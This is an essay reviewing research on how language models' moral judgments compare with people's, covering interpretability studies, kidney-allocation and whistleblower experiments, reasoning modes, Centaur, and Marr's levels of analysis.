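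Each prompt's list ranked neurons from most to least active. The first neuron with an ethical description was typically third in trolley cases and ninth in other prompts. When the prompt asked the model to rank the moral foundations, the first such neuron was 78th, even though that prompt was full of moral words. Neurons whose descriptions matched the setting, such as railways or medicine, were often near the top. Changing how the trolley was diverted altered the top eight neurons somewhat more than changing who was on the tracks.

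Dasdan and colleagues suggest that concrete harm may activate ethics-related neurons more than moral vocabulary does. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that some sparse-autoencoder features respond to "morally", because those features came from the last word of the prompt, whereas the neuron scores covered the whole prompt and the model's reply. A neuron could therefore rank highly because the reply discussed ethics. The neuron audit changed nothing inside the model, so it can't show whether any of these neurons influenced a verdict.

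The four studies are compatible, because models can represent different moral concerns separately and still turn them into verdicts with the same heads they use for other evaluations. None of the studies found a component that models need only for moral judgments.

### Is this how people do it?

The shared heads look more like the general capacity that Haidt, Sripada and Stich describe than like Turiel's separate domain. But the sharing is weak evidence that models resemble people, because a simple program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative would also use the same components for every subject.

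The results also don't count strongly against a model having something like Turiel's distinction. Turiel's main evidence concerns whether an act would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, or in a place with different customs, and the 227 pairs test neither. A model could use the same heads to call hitting and wearing pyjamas "wrong" but treat the teacher's permission as relevant only to the pyjamas. Researchers could test for this by adding permission to matched moral and etiquette cases. If permission changed only the etiquette verdicts, they could then trace which components caused the difference.

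Researchers also disagree about whether moral judgment is distinct in humans, so there is no agreed human standard for a model to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* covers continuing debate over whether the distinction exists and what it consists of. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris describes how work in several fields has led many researchers to conclude that moral judgment is neither a distinctive kind of judgment nor the product of a specific process. Liga and colleagues take no side and say their results describe components of language models rather than human judgment.

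Some accounts give moral language a larger role. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) starts by observing that people use moralised language about some norms and not others. If that is part of what makes a norm moral, a component that tracked which norms people talk about this way would be relevant. The features that respond to "morally" don't track this, since they are nearly as active when the word follows a description of a harvest.

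No study has yet fully explained a human moral effect in a model at the level of circuits. The 227 pairs contain no contrasts between accidents and attempts, actions and omissions, or good and bad side effects. The ten selected heads account for only about a fifth to a quarter of the models' preferences on those pairs, and nobody knows exactly what each head computes. The layer patching that removed the side-effect asymmetry was too broad to isolate a circuit, and the experiments with emotion directions did not trace how a model normally reaches a verdict.

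A sensible first test of the side-effect asymmetry would be to remove the general evaluation heads while a model judges whether Knobe's chairman acted intentionally. If the gap between the harm and help cases disappeared but the model could still tell a deliberate act from an accident, that would suggest that its general evaluation of the outcome affects its judgment of intention. Researchers would still have to find out how the evaluation affects that judgment.

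## What do differences between model and human judgments reveal?

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can look for differences between its judgments and people's, whereas removing heads or patching layers requires the model's files. A particular difference may also fit one of the four readings much better than the rest, while another match barely helps to choose between them.

A difference between model and human judgments doesn't by itself show how the model works, because many things could cause it. The researcher first checks that the difference persists across new wordings, repeated sampling and, ideally, a second group of people. The researcher then lists possible causes that predict different results, and changes one while holding the others fixed. If the difference shrinks, grows or reverses, that cause probably contributes to it. If it stays the same, the researcher can test another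 cause.

The right test depends on how the model's judgments differ from people's. The model may show a human effect too strongly or too weakly, as early assistants did when outcomes swayed their judgments far more than people's. It may lack a human effect, as Nie and colleagues' models seemed to lack the distinction between harm as a means and harm as a side effect. It may show an extra effect, such as the bias towards "no" or the shifts with emotion words that Saim and Jiang's four participants didn't show. Or its judgments may relate to each other differently, for example if people think less of someone whose motives seem hostile and the model doesn't.

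### Who should get the kidney?

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hadi Hosseini, Samarth Khanna and Leona Pierce found a large difference between model and human judgments and tested several possible causes. They gave 12 models cases that an earlier study had given to people, in which two patients need the same donated kidney. Only Patient B has a history of smoking, heavy drinking, drug abuse or poor diet, any of which can lead to kidney failure. They ran seven of the models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

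Models and people both held B responsible for the habit, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. When B gave up the habit after the diagnosis, both rated B less responsible for missing out on the kidney, by 0.89 points in models and 0.79 in people, but their ratings of B's responsibility for the habit itself hardly changed.

People and the models disagreed about who should get the kidney. In cases where B had quit and had the same prospects as A, 67.6% of people gave it to A, 3.2% gave it to B, and the rest chose to decide at random. The models chose to decide at random 82.6% of the time. They also agreed more strongly than people did that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's behaviour (5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9).

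Hosseini and colleagues then changed several things that might have caused this.

| Possible cause | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The models like the phrase "decide randomly" | Offer to "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" instead | Models still preferred chance |
| Questions about responsibility influenced the choice | Ask only who should get the kidney | Models still preferred chance |
| Something about kidneys matters | Use lung cancer treatment or hip surgery | Models still preferred chance, and chose A 12% of the time for lungs, 16% for kidneys and 23% for hips |
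| The models answered too hastily | Turn reasoning on | Models still preferred chance |

In the hip cases, smoking doesn't cause the arthritis but does make the operation riskier. When Claude Haiku 4.5 answered without reasoning, it chose A in 85% of the hip cases and in none of the kidney or lung cases. The model may treat a habit as a reason not to choose a patient when it affects how well the treatment will work, but not as a reason the patient deserves treatment less. The average shift across models was not statistically significant, so varying B's prospects in the kidney case would be a better test.

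Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable commitment to fair procedures. They accept that post-training plausibly reinforces it but doubt that it fully explains the commitment, partly because the models call the alternative unfair and keep doing so when they reason. I don't find this very persuasive, because post-training could teach a model to call a policy unfair as easily as to avoid choosing it. All the models were assistants, so the obvious next step is to give the same cases to base models.

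Whether B knew about the health risk also affected the models' judgments much more than people's. In some versions B knew, and in others B didn't know and had no easy way to find out. People's ratings barely changed, but nearly every model configuration assigned much less responsibility and fault to B when B didn't know. The models were about as lenient when a person or an AI had told B that the habit was safe. Among models without reasoning, the share of choices for A fell from 37.4% when B knew the risk to 12.6% when B couldn't easily have known.

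Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models follow the medical principle of informed consent more closely than people do. Another possibility is that people doubted a smoker could be unaware that smoking is harmful, while the models accepted the case as written. Participants who judged Cushman's welding stories cared a great deal about what the characters believed, so it would be odd if people thought ignorance irrelevant here. A case about an invented hazard, such as a herbal tea that slowly damages the kidneys, would test this explanation. If people became as lenient as the models, the original difference would have come from how far each accepted the story, and their moral principles might be much the same.

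### Exaggerated and reversed effects

Almeida and colleagues had already found many differences in 2023 and 2024, when they repeated eight experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. In the experiment based on Knobe's chairman story, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro always labeled the harm intentional and never labeled the help intentional. Among Knobe's participants, 82% said the harm was intentional and 23% said the help was.

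A model that always gives the majority answer would produce this result, because it would turn a human gap of 59 percentage points into one of 100. It would also erase other gaps. If 90% of people condemned one act and 60% condemned another, the model would condemn both every time. The same cause can therefore exaggerate one effect and hide another. GPT-4's judgments of deception fit this explanation fairly well. In six of nine cases it gave the same answer every time, whereas 10% to 40% of people departed from the expected answer.

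Some effects ran in opposite directions in models and people, which can't be explained by models always giving the majority answer. In an experiment on consent, people judged the consent of a capable adult who hadn't thought the decision through to be slightly more valid than that of an adult who had (averages of 6.38 and 5.98), while the models judged it less valid. Philosophers, lawyers and medical ethicists generally hold that valid consent must be autonomous, so here, as in the kidney cases, the models were closer to what specialists write than to what ordinary people answer. This would fit the absorbed-text reading if models learn their view of consent mainly from specialist writing. However, the human difference was small and only borderline significant when Almeida and colleagues reanalysed the data.

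An experiment on causation gives a better clue to how the models reached their answers. In the scenario, Suzy and Billy both arrive in a room at 9 a.m. and a motion detector goes off. Suzy was supposed to be there, and Billy was either allowed in or told to stay away. Breaking the rule makes participants call Billy more of a cause if it takes two people to set off the detector, but less of a cause if one person is enough.

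The psychologists who ran the original experiment think that a broken rule makes people imagine what would have happened if nobody had broken it. If Billy had stayed away, a detector that needs two people would not have gone off, but one that needs only one person would still have gone off because of Suzy. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro rated the rule-breaking Billy as more of a cause in both versions, so they probably didn't compare what happened with this alternative as people seem to. A general negative evaluation of Billy may have raised their ratings of his causal role, which would be consistent with Liga and colleagues' finding that other models use the same heads for many kinds of evaluation. But GPT-4's effect was smaller when one person was enough, so its ratings depended partly on how the detector worked.

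An overall comparison with people would have missed this. Across the 16 versions of the experiment, GPT-4's average ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with people's, although its effect did not reverse. Claude 2.1's ratings had a correlation of −0.01, although its effect reversed as people's did. (The reversal in Claude 2.1 was small and uncertain.)

### Similar verdicts but different motives

The whistleblower study *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, by Xiaoyan Wu and Jean-Claude Dreher, looks at how several judgments of one person fit together. In the study's scenario, Dr Schmitt bills a health insurer for treatment that patients never received. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either says nothing or tells the hospital's compliance department, an outside regulator or a newspaper. Participants rated Bauer's motives and moral character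 on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher compared published ratings from two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742, with those of five models.

The models largely reproduced people's ranking of Bauer's character across the four versions. In the smaller group's version of the story, the correlations were between 0.90 and 0.95, but each was calculated from only four averages. A high correlation can also hide important differences, as with Llama-3.1-8B, which had a correlation of 0.92 but rated Bauer's character almost the same for saying nothing (4.09) and for going to a newspaper (4.08).

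The motives differed more. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| | People | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +1.12 | +2.21 | +0.62 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +1.74 | +4.95 | +0.62 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +1.74 | +2.15 | +0.65 |
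| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −1.06 | −2.76 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.20 | +0.49 | +0.26 |

People thought that a whistleblower acted more from duty and hostility than a silent colleague did, but no more from a wish to help. All five models rated the whistleblower's wish to help higher than the colleague's, and none raised its hostility rating as much as people did. The models' ratings were typically 1.1 to 1.4 points from the averages in both human samples, so these differences don't come from one unusual sample.

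Perceived hostility was also generally less strongly related to character ratings in the models than in people. With the other motives held constant, people rated Bauer's character 0.13 to 0.15 points lower for each extra point of hostility they perceived. In the models, the change ranged from −0.07 to +0.01 in most cases. The difference from people was significant in four of the five models and just missed significance in Gemini-2.5-Pro. It was most reliable in DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, where it remained significant more than 99% of the time when Wu and Dreher repeated the test on samples of equal size, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. Many of the models' ratings were near the top of the scale, which can distort such relationships.

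Wu and Dreher warn that these relationships don't reveal how people or models compute their judgments, because each respondent gave all the ratings together. A model might infer Bauer's motives and use them to judge character, or it might form one favourable impression that raises every flattering rating. Such an impression would explain why the wish to help rose along with character, but it should also have lowered hostility, which fell in three models and rose in two.

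A researcher could separate these possibilities by asking about each motive in a new session and varying whether the report helps anyone. Suppose Bauer reports the fraud after the insurer has already recovered its money and Schmitt has retired. The "wish to help" rating should stay high if the model relies on a general good impression of Bauer, and fall if it infers Bauer's purpose. Comparing base models with assistants would show whether post-training leads models to rate whistleblowers as kinder.

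Another apparent difference in the study shows why the human data need checking too. One group of people read that the fraud had just happened in their team, and the other read that they had heard about it some time later. The second group rated Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower, but the models' ratings changed by at most 0.07. The human groups also differed in age and in how researchers had recruited them, so nobody knows whether the models missed a real effect of the wording.

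### Reasoning as a cause to change

Reasoning mode is convenient for this kind of test because researchers can often turn it on or off without changing the model's weights. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Sai Sourabh Madur gave five models 100 moral scenarios and collected three answers per scenario in each mode. Each answer included a yes-or-no verdict and the ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, that the model said best described its thinking. The table shows how often the majority answer changed between modes.

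| | Average length of reasoning (tokens) | Verdict changed | Ethical theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning rarely changed the verdict, but Claude used only 33 tokens of reasoning, which is hardly enough to reconsider a dilemma. Gemini's reasoning could not be switched off completely, so its comparison was between minimal and low reasoning. Some of the changes must also be noise, because even within one mode, the three verdicts disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model, and the three theories on up to 22. Comparing two sets of answers that were both given without reasoning would show how many changes to expect from chance alone.

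Reasoning seemed to bring the models closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without it. The average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. But Madur chose these scenarios because the models had disagreed on them, so chance alone would probably produce somewhat more agreement the next time, even without reasoning. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that the models disagreed with reasoning on four of the other 79 scenarios, where they had agreed without it.

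None of this shows whether reasoning makes models more human-like, since Madur didn't compare the verdicts with people's. To find out, researchers need to see how reasoning changes a known difference between models and people. Step-by-step reasoning roughly halved the omission bias in Lee and colleagues' paired frames, so that bias seems to depend partly on answering without working through the outcomes. In the kidney cases, reasoning raised ratings of B's responsibility in five of seven model families, often bringing them closer to people's, but the models still favored deciding at random. A lack of reasoning is therefore a poor explanation for that preference. Other possible explanations include a principle that the model applies consistently and a habit from post-training that affects both the reasoning and the answer.

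### Do the stated reasons shape the verdict?

A model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily show what caused its verdict. In most of the kidney cases where a reasoning model held B highly responsible but still chose chance, the model acknowledged B's responsibility in its written reasoning, then set it aside for the sake of fairness. But a model that was going to choose chance anyway could have written the same text to justify its choice.

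In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined how well models' reasons fit their choices. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. Other language models sorted the reasons into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to applying abstract principles. About 86% of the responses fell into the two highest stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. Prompting made no significant difference, and even the smallest model mostly gave reasons at these stages.

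Overall, the models' reasons and choices were strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, often gave higher-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of lower stages. They call this "moral decoupling" and suspect that alignment training teaches models to sound morally mature without teaching them to reason that way.

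That may be right, but the mismatch is hard to interpret. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people at the same stage can make opposite choices. Someone might refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for everyone's property rights, so the refusal alone doesn't reveal their stage. The judges were also models that had probably learned to rate the same kind of language highly, and no people checked their classifications. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and can't prove the training caused the pattern.

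Madur's results raise a similar doubt about labels. In every model, reasoning changed the ethical theory the model named more often than it changed the verdict, which suggests that the label is only weakly related to the decision. But there were six labels and only two verdicts, so the labels could change in more ways, and different theories often recommend the same action. For three models, the label matched the ethical vocabulary in the written reasoning at least 90% of the time. The figure for Claude was 24%, but only 25 of its 286 reasoning texts contained any of the words Madur looked for.

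Changing the reasons would be more informative than classifying them. In the kidney case, a researcher could delete the sentences about fairness from the model's reasoning, or replace them with an argument that B should go without the kidney, and have the model continue to a verdict. If it then gave the kidney to A, that would show that the written reasons can affect its choice. If it still chose to decide by chance, the original text was probably more of a justification than a cause. Replacing other sentences of similar length would show whether any edit has the same effect.

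Almeida and colleagues point out that people overestimate how well they can explain things and have little access to some of their own mental processes. That evidence isn't specifically about morality, but in Hauser and colleagues' trolley study, most participants could not justify their own pattern of answers. A model whose explanation doesn't reflect what produced its verdict would therefore resemble people in that respect. The difference may be that models nearly always supply a principle, while people often fail to find one. To compare models with people fairly, a researcher could give models the Ned and Oscar cases, ask them to justify any difference between their two verdicts, and score the justifications as Hauser and colleagues scored people's.

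## At what level could human and machine moral judgment be the same?

A person and a model can both advise against a vaccine and give the same reason, yet reach that advice in quite different ways. Whether they judge "the same way" depends on what we compare. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can describe a system that processes information. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure it follows and its representations, the forms in which it holds information. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

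One of Marr's examples was a cash register. It adds prices, so the total doesn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters them. It could add in decimal or binary, with gears or transistors. Two registers can therefore be the same at the computational level but differ at the other two levels.

### Methods for each level

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend methods from cognitive science for studying models at each level. At the computational level, researchers can start from the training objective, which is known because developers choose it. A base model learns to predict the next token, so it should do better when the correct answer is common text, even if how common it is has nothing to do with the task. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was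 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Newer models may count better, but the same reasoning suggests a test for moral judgment. If a model's verdict changes when it has to express that verdict with a rarer word, the model is partly solving the problem of predicting the next token.

Another method is to check whether a system's judgments fit together. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-4's estimates systematically break such rules, much as people's do. The paired frames about the injured deer allow a similar check. If only the outcome matters, then

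P(yes, tell the friend to euthanise the deer) + P(yes, stop the friend) = 1

because the two answers lead to opposite outcomes. Across all the pairs in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, Gemma-3-12B's rates of "yes" in the two frames added up to only about 0.46. People with omission bias would also fall short of 1.

At the algorithmic level, researchers use behaviour to infer the steps behind an answer. Mistakes are useful evidence. When shown a red square and a blue circle, models that process images sometimes report a red circle, as people do when they have to take in several objects at once. Similarity judgments are also useful. If people group moral cases by whether someone acted, and a model groups them by setting, the two probably represent the cases differently even if their verdicts agree. Word associations can reveal biases that direct questions miss. When asked whether women are bad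 at management, GPT-4 warned against stereotypes, but it often matched "home" and "wedding" with Julia and "office" and "salary" with Ben.

Researchers study the implementation level with probing and activation patching. Ku and colleagues note that procedure and implementation are hard to separate in neural networks. For example, the attention heads that models use for moral and other evaluations are physical parts of the model, but they are also a clue to its procedure.

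### Omission bias at three levels

The table sets out what it would mean for a model to share people's omission bias at each level.

| Level | What sameness would mean | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Both weigh the same things, such as counting harm from acting more heavily | Their choices shift together as the stakes and responsibilities change | The model's preference depends on something that doesn't affect people's, such as whether inaction means "no" |
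| Algorithmic | Both reach the answer by the same steps, using similar representations | They make the same mistakes, haste affects them alike, and altering a step inside the model changes its choice as predicted | They make different mistakes, or altering the supposed step changes nothing |
| Implementation | The same kinds of physical parts do the work | Brain circuits and model components correspond in detail | Brains use living cells, and models run as arithmetic on computer chips |

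Nobody expects a match in the bottom row. The top row might seem easy to establish, since it concerns only what the system does, but matching answers don't settle even that. In Baron and Ritov's vaccine experiment, the hesitant participants would on average accept at most about 5 deaths per 10,000 from a vaccine against a flu that kills 10. Suppose a model sets the same limit. At least two rules would produce it:

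- Rule A: vaccinate if 2 × vaccine deaths < flu deaths
- Rule B: vaccinate if flu deaths − vaccine deaths > 5

Rule A counts a death caused by acting as twice as bad as one caused by inaction. Rule B applies the same penalty to acting, however many lives are at stake.

| Flu deaths per 10,000 | Rule A accepts a vaccine that kills | Rule B accepts a vaccine that kills |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | fewer than 2 | none (it never vaccinates) |
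| 10 | fewer than 5 | fewer than 5 |
| 100 | fewer than 50 | fewer than 95 |

A researcher who tested only the flu that kills 10 would find perfect agreement between a person who follows Rule A and a model that follows Rule B. Varying the death rate would show that they follow different rules. But if raters follow Rule A, this test wouldn't expose a model that was working out which advice a rater would approve of. To detect such a model, the researcher would have to change who the model thinks will read its answer.

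Two systems can also follow the same rule by different procedures. One might estimate both risks, double the risk from acting and compare them. The other might start from doing nothing and search for a strong enough reason to act. Time pressure should make the first system's answers noisier but push the second towards inaction, because it has less time to find a reason. Step-by-step reasoning reduced omission bias in Lee and colleagues' models, which fits the second procedure. To claim that people use it too, a researcher would need to show that more time to think also reduces their omission bias.

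### A shared bias against driverless cars

People tend to blame a machine more than a human for the same accident. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share this bias. They suggest that it may have different causes in people and models.

The first study reused a Chinese experiment in which 325 people read about a fatal crash caused by either the driver or the automated system of a car that both could drive. People blamed the system more (7.92 out of 10, compared with 7.42 for the driver). GPT-4 also assigned more blame to the system (9.01, compared with 8.30), but GPT-3.5's ratings did not differ significantly.

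For the third study, Chu and colleagues wrote a new story that the models were unlikely to have seen. In it, either a supermarket's delivery driver or its fully automated vehicle kills a pedestrian while swerving to avoid a car that suddenly changes lane. They gave the story to 259 people in China and ran 234 chats with each model.

| | Blame, machine | Blame, human driver | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
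|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

GPT-4's bias was about twice as large as people's when measured in points. It looks five times as large in standard deviations because the model's answers varied so little.

Two explanations that psychologists have proposed for why people blame machines more don't fit the models well. One is that a crash caused by a machine upsets people more, and the other is that people see the machine's action as more intentional. GPT-4 reported stronger negative feelings about the machine's crash, but Chu and colleagues doubt that it has feelings that could drive its judgments. In their second study, which used four accidents from an American experiment, GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less right than the human driver's, as people tend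 to. But it rated the action as less intentional, whereas the Americans had rated it as more intentional. Both models tended to explain that a driverless car follows its program and has no intentions.

This suggests different causes but doesn't prove them. The second study didn't measure blame, so the reversed ratings of intention and the bias in blame come from different stories. A model may also deny that machines have intentions because post-training taught it to, whatever produces its other ratings. The cause in humans is unclear too, since people in the third study blamed the machine more but didn't report being more upset by its crash.

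The bias may be against companies rather than machines. In the first and third studies, the question about the automated car asked how much to blame the system *and its manufacturer*, while the other version asked only about the driver. People and models might both blame a company more than an employee. Asking about the system alone in one version and the manufacturer alone in another would test this explanation. If people's bias came from the machine and GPT-4's from the manufacturer, their ratings would reflect different judgments despite being biased in the same direction.

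### Is a model that predicts people a model of their minds?

The most ambitious claim of similarity concerns Centaur, the Llama model trained further on human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) argue in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* that understanding the whole mind requires one theory for everything from memory to planning, and that a single model that predicts behaviour in any domain is an important step towards that theory.

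Much evidence suggests that Centaur predicts people's choices well. It did better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average error score corresponds to giving participants' actual choices a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models and 56% for the original Llama. It also predicted choices in a familiar task with a new story, in a game with an extra option, and in logical reasoning, which its training on human choices had left out. Its uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to make it, and its hidden states predicted their brain activity better than Llama's did. A model that keeps predicting correctly as the tasks change is less likely to have learned only a separate trick for each one.

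Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, reply that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it, and that nothing in Centaur imposes the basic limits of human cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, add that a theory of the mind has to rule some behaviour out. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but the method behind Centaur could fit data from imaginary people who did. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur predicted people's choices in economic games much better than an artificial agent's (64% and 35%). This shows that the finished model is tuned to people, but it doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' objection that the same training could have tuned it to almost anything.

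Centaur may also predict choices by solving a different problem from the one the participants were solving. Liu and Ding removed the task instructions from its prompts, or replaced them with an instruction always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did in all four tasks, and in two it did so even when it saw only the earlier choices. The participants were trying to win points or learn a rule, but a model that sees only a string of choices can only continue the string, although Centaur does normally use the rest of the prompt.

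Good prediction can hide a difference of this kind. Suppose someone plays the left of two slot machines 50 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays the right one 50 times. A rule that always predicts the previous choice gets 98 of the last 99 choices right, but it would never switch if it played the game itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, therefore had Centaur play such games using only its own earlier choices. It predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less well when the better machine changed, and in some runs it never adapted. Binz and colleagues had run a similar test with another slot-machine game, in which Centaur scored about as well as people (54.1 points to their 52.8). Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur played this game differently from people despite the similar scores, because its choices didn't respond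 to the number of turns left as people's do.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, report that other language models predicted choices in one task about as well as Centaur after reading a description of the task, without training on human choices. The comparison used only 300 human decisions, so the lack of a significant difference between some of these models and Centaur is weak evidence that they predict equally well. The researchers' main argument, that matching people's answers isn't enough, doesn't depend on this comparison. They also want to see human-like mistakes and response times, and internal structure that matches a theory of how people do the task.

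Centaur's record is a reason to take it seriously as a predictor of moral judgment, though *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reports that when moral cases were reworded, Centaur's judgments followed the change in meaning less closely than people's did. A predictor that is not itself a theory can still help researchers find one. Binz and colleagues looked at choices between products that Centaur predicted well and a simple rule did not, which led them to a revised rule that a person can understand and that fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

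### Does the hardware matter?

Functionalism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960, holds that something is a mental state because of how it relates to inputs, outputs and other mental states, whatever it is made of. A functionalist can therefore accept that a model and a person judge by the same procedure, even though one runs on chips and the other on neurons. But the states between input and output must also play the same roles, so matching outputs aren't enough. If people infer that the chairman doesn't care about the environment and blame him because of it, a model would need some state that stands for his indifference, depends on what he says and affects how much it blames him.

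Da Pelo and colleagues complain that researchers often adopt a cruder version, in which the same answers imply the same mind. An aeroplane flies, but it tells us little about how a bird flies. They accept that demanding ever more similarity is hopeless too, since only a bird is exactly like a bird. Researchers therefore have to choose which features matter. They propose listing the mechanisms that a psychological theory requires and scoring a model by how many it has. This is hard to apply to moral judgment because Haidt's and Greene's theories would produce different lists.

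Other critics think the source of knowledge matters as well as procedure. Lin argues that people build knowledge from sensory and emotional experience and add symbols later, a view associated with the psychologist Jean Piaget, whereas a language model has only symbols. People blind from birth, for example, can infer a lot about how animals look, but their knowledge of the animals' colours doesn't fully match that of sighted people. But text does convey some of the structure of experience. Ku and colleagues describe language models that, like people, rated musical tones as less similar the further apart they were in pitch, but as more similar again at an octave.

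Some philosophers also tie moral judgment to concern for others. They hold that someone who sincerely thinks an act is wrong must be at least slightly motivated not to do it. On that view, a system that condemned the chairman but cared about nothing would be reporting what people call wrong, not making a moral judgment of its own. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, including May, raise a related worry in their *Nature* paper on moral competence. They call it the facsimile problem, meaning that a model may imitate reasoning without genuine understanding. A functionalist could answer that concern can also be defined by what it does, which is to draw attention to harm and make someone give things up to prevent it. A researcher could then test whether a model's verdicts affect what it does when acting on them means giving something up.

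Experiments can help settle this dispute only if the critics are making a prediction. If they mean that a body, a childhood or concern for others changes how people reach their verdicts, then models should differ from people in ways that tests can find. If they mean that nothing that lacks these can make a moral judgment, no result about a model's answers or circuits could prove them wrong, because on their view a model could use the same procedure as a person and still not be making a moral judgment.

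### Competence, performance and fair standards

Before treating a difference as evidence about how a model judges, a researcher should ask whether it reflects the model's ability or the conditions of the test. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates how performance can overstate or understate competence, as when a student passes without knowing the subject by cheating, or fails because of anxiety despite knowing it.

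The line between competence and performance is less obvious in a language model. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This suits base models, which may distinguish harm from help in their probabilities but be unable to use a rating scale. The paper also discusses an opposing view, that a model has no gap between competence and performance because its behaviour always follows directly from what it has learned.

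*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that explaining away an awkward result as a performance problem requires independent evidence, which researchers rarely provide even for people. Suppose an assistant weighs harms as people do but also tends to say "no". Researchers could test whether this tendency is a performance problem by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. If the difference from people disappeared, it would be fair to call it one. If the assistant still preferred inaction more than people do, the difference would probably lie in how it judges.

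Researchers can also hold models to standards that people would fail. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. For example, researchers might expect a model to give the same verdict on 16 versions of a prompt without checking whether people would. Test conditions can also unfairly favor people. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that people often get instructions, practice and attention checks, while models have to answer without preparation.

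A fairer standard is how much people differ from each other. If a typical participant agrees with the majority on 80% of cases, a model that also agrees on 80% is about as close to the majority as a person is. A model that agrees on 100% is a better guide to what most people think but less like a typical participant.

### From similar answers to the same procedure

The following claims run roughly from weakest to strongest, and evidence for one doesn't automatically support the next.

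1. **The model gives similar answers.** Its answers should differ from people's by no more than people's differ from each other, over many cases and several wordings.
2. **It responds to the same features.** This needs pairs of cases that differ in one respect, such as action or omission, with effects of similar direction and size in people and the model.
3. **It solves the same problem.** The match should hold in new cases chosen because rival rules disagree about them, as Rules A and B do about a flu that kills 100. It should also hold when the model has a different idea of who is asking.
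4. **It goes wrong in the same ways.** People and the model should make similar mistakes, and haste, order and distraction should affect them similarly.
5. **It uses similar representations.** Both should find the same cases alike. Changing the model's representation of, say, who caused the harm should change its verdict, and changing people's beliefs about who caused it should change theirs.
6. **It uses the same procedure.** Researchers would have to state the steps in advance, show with experiments that people follow them, and then alter each step inside the model and get the predicted change in its verdict. For most of the moral effects that researchers have tested on models, psychologists still disagree about the steps that people follow.
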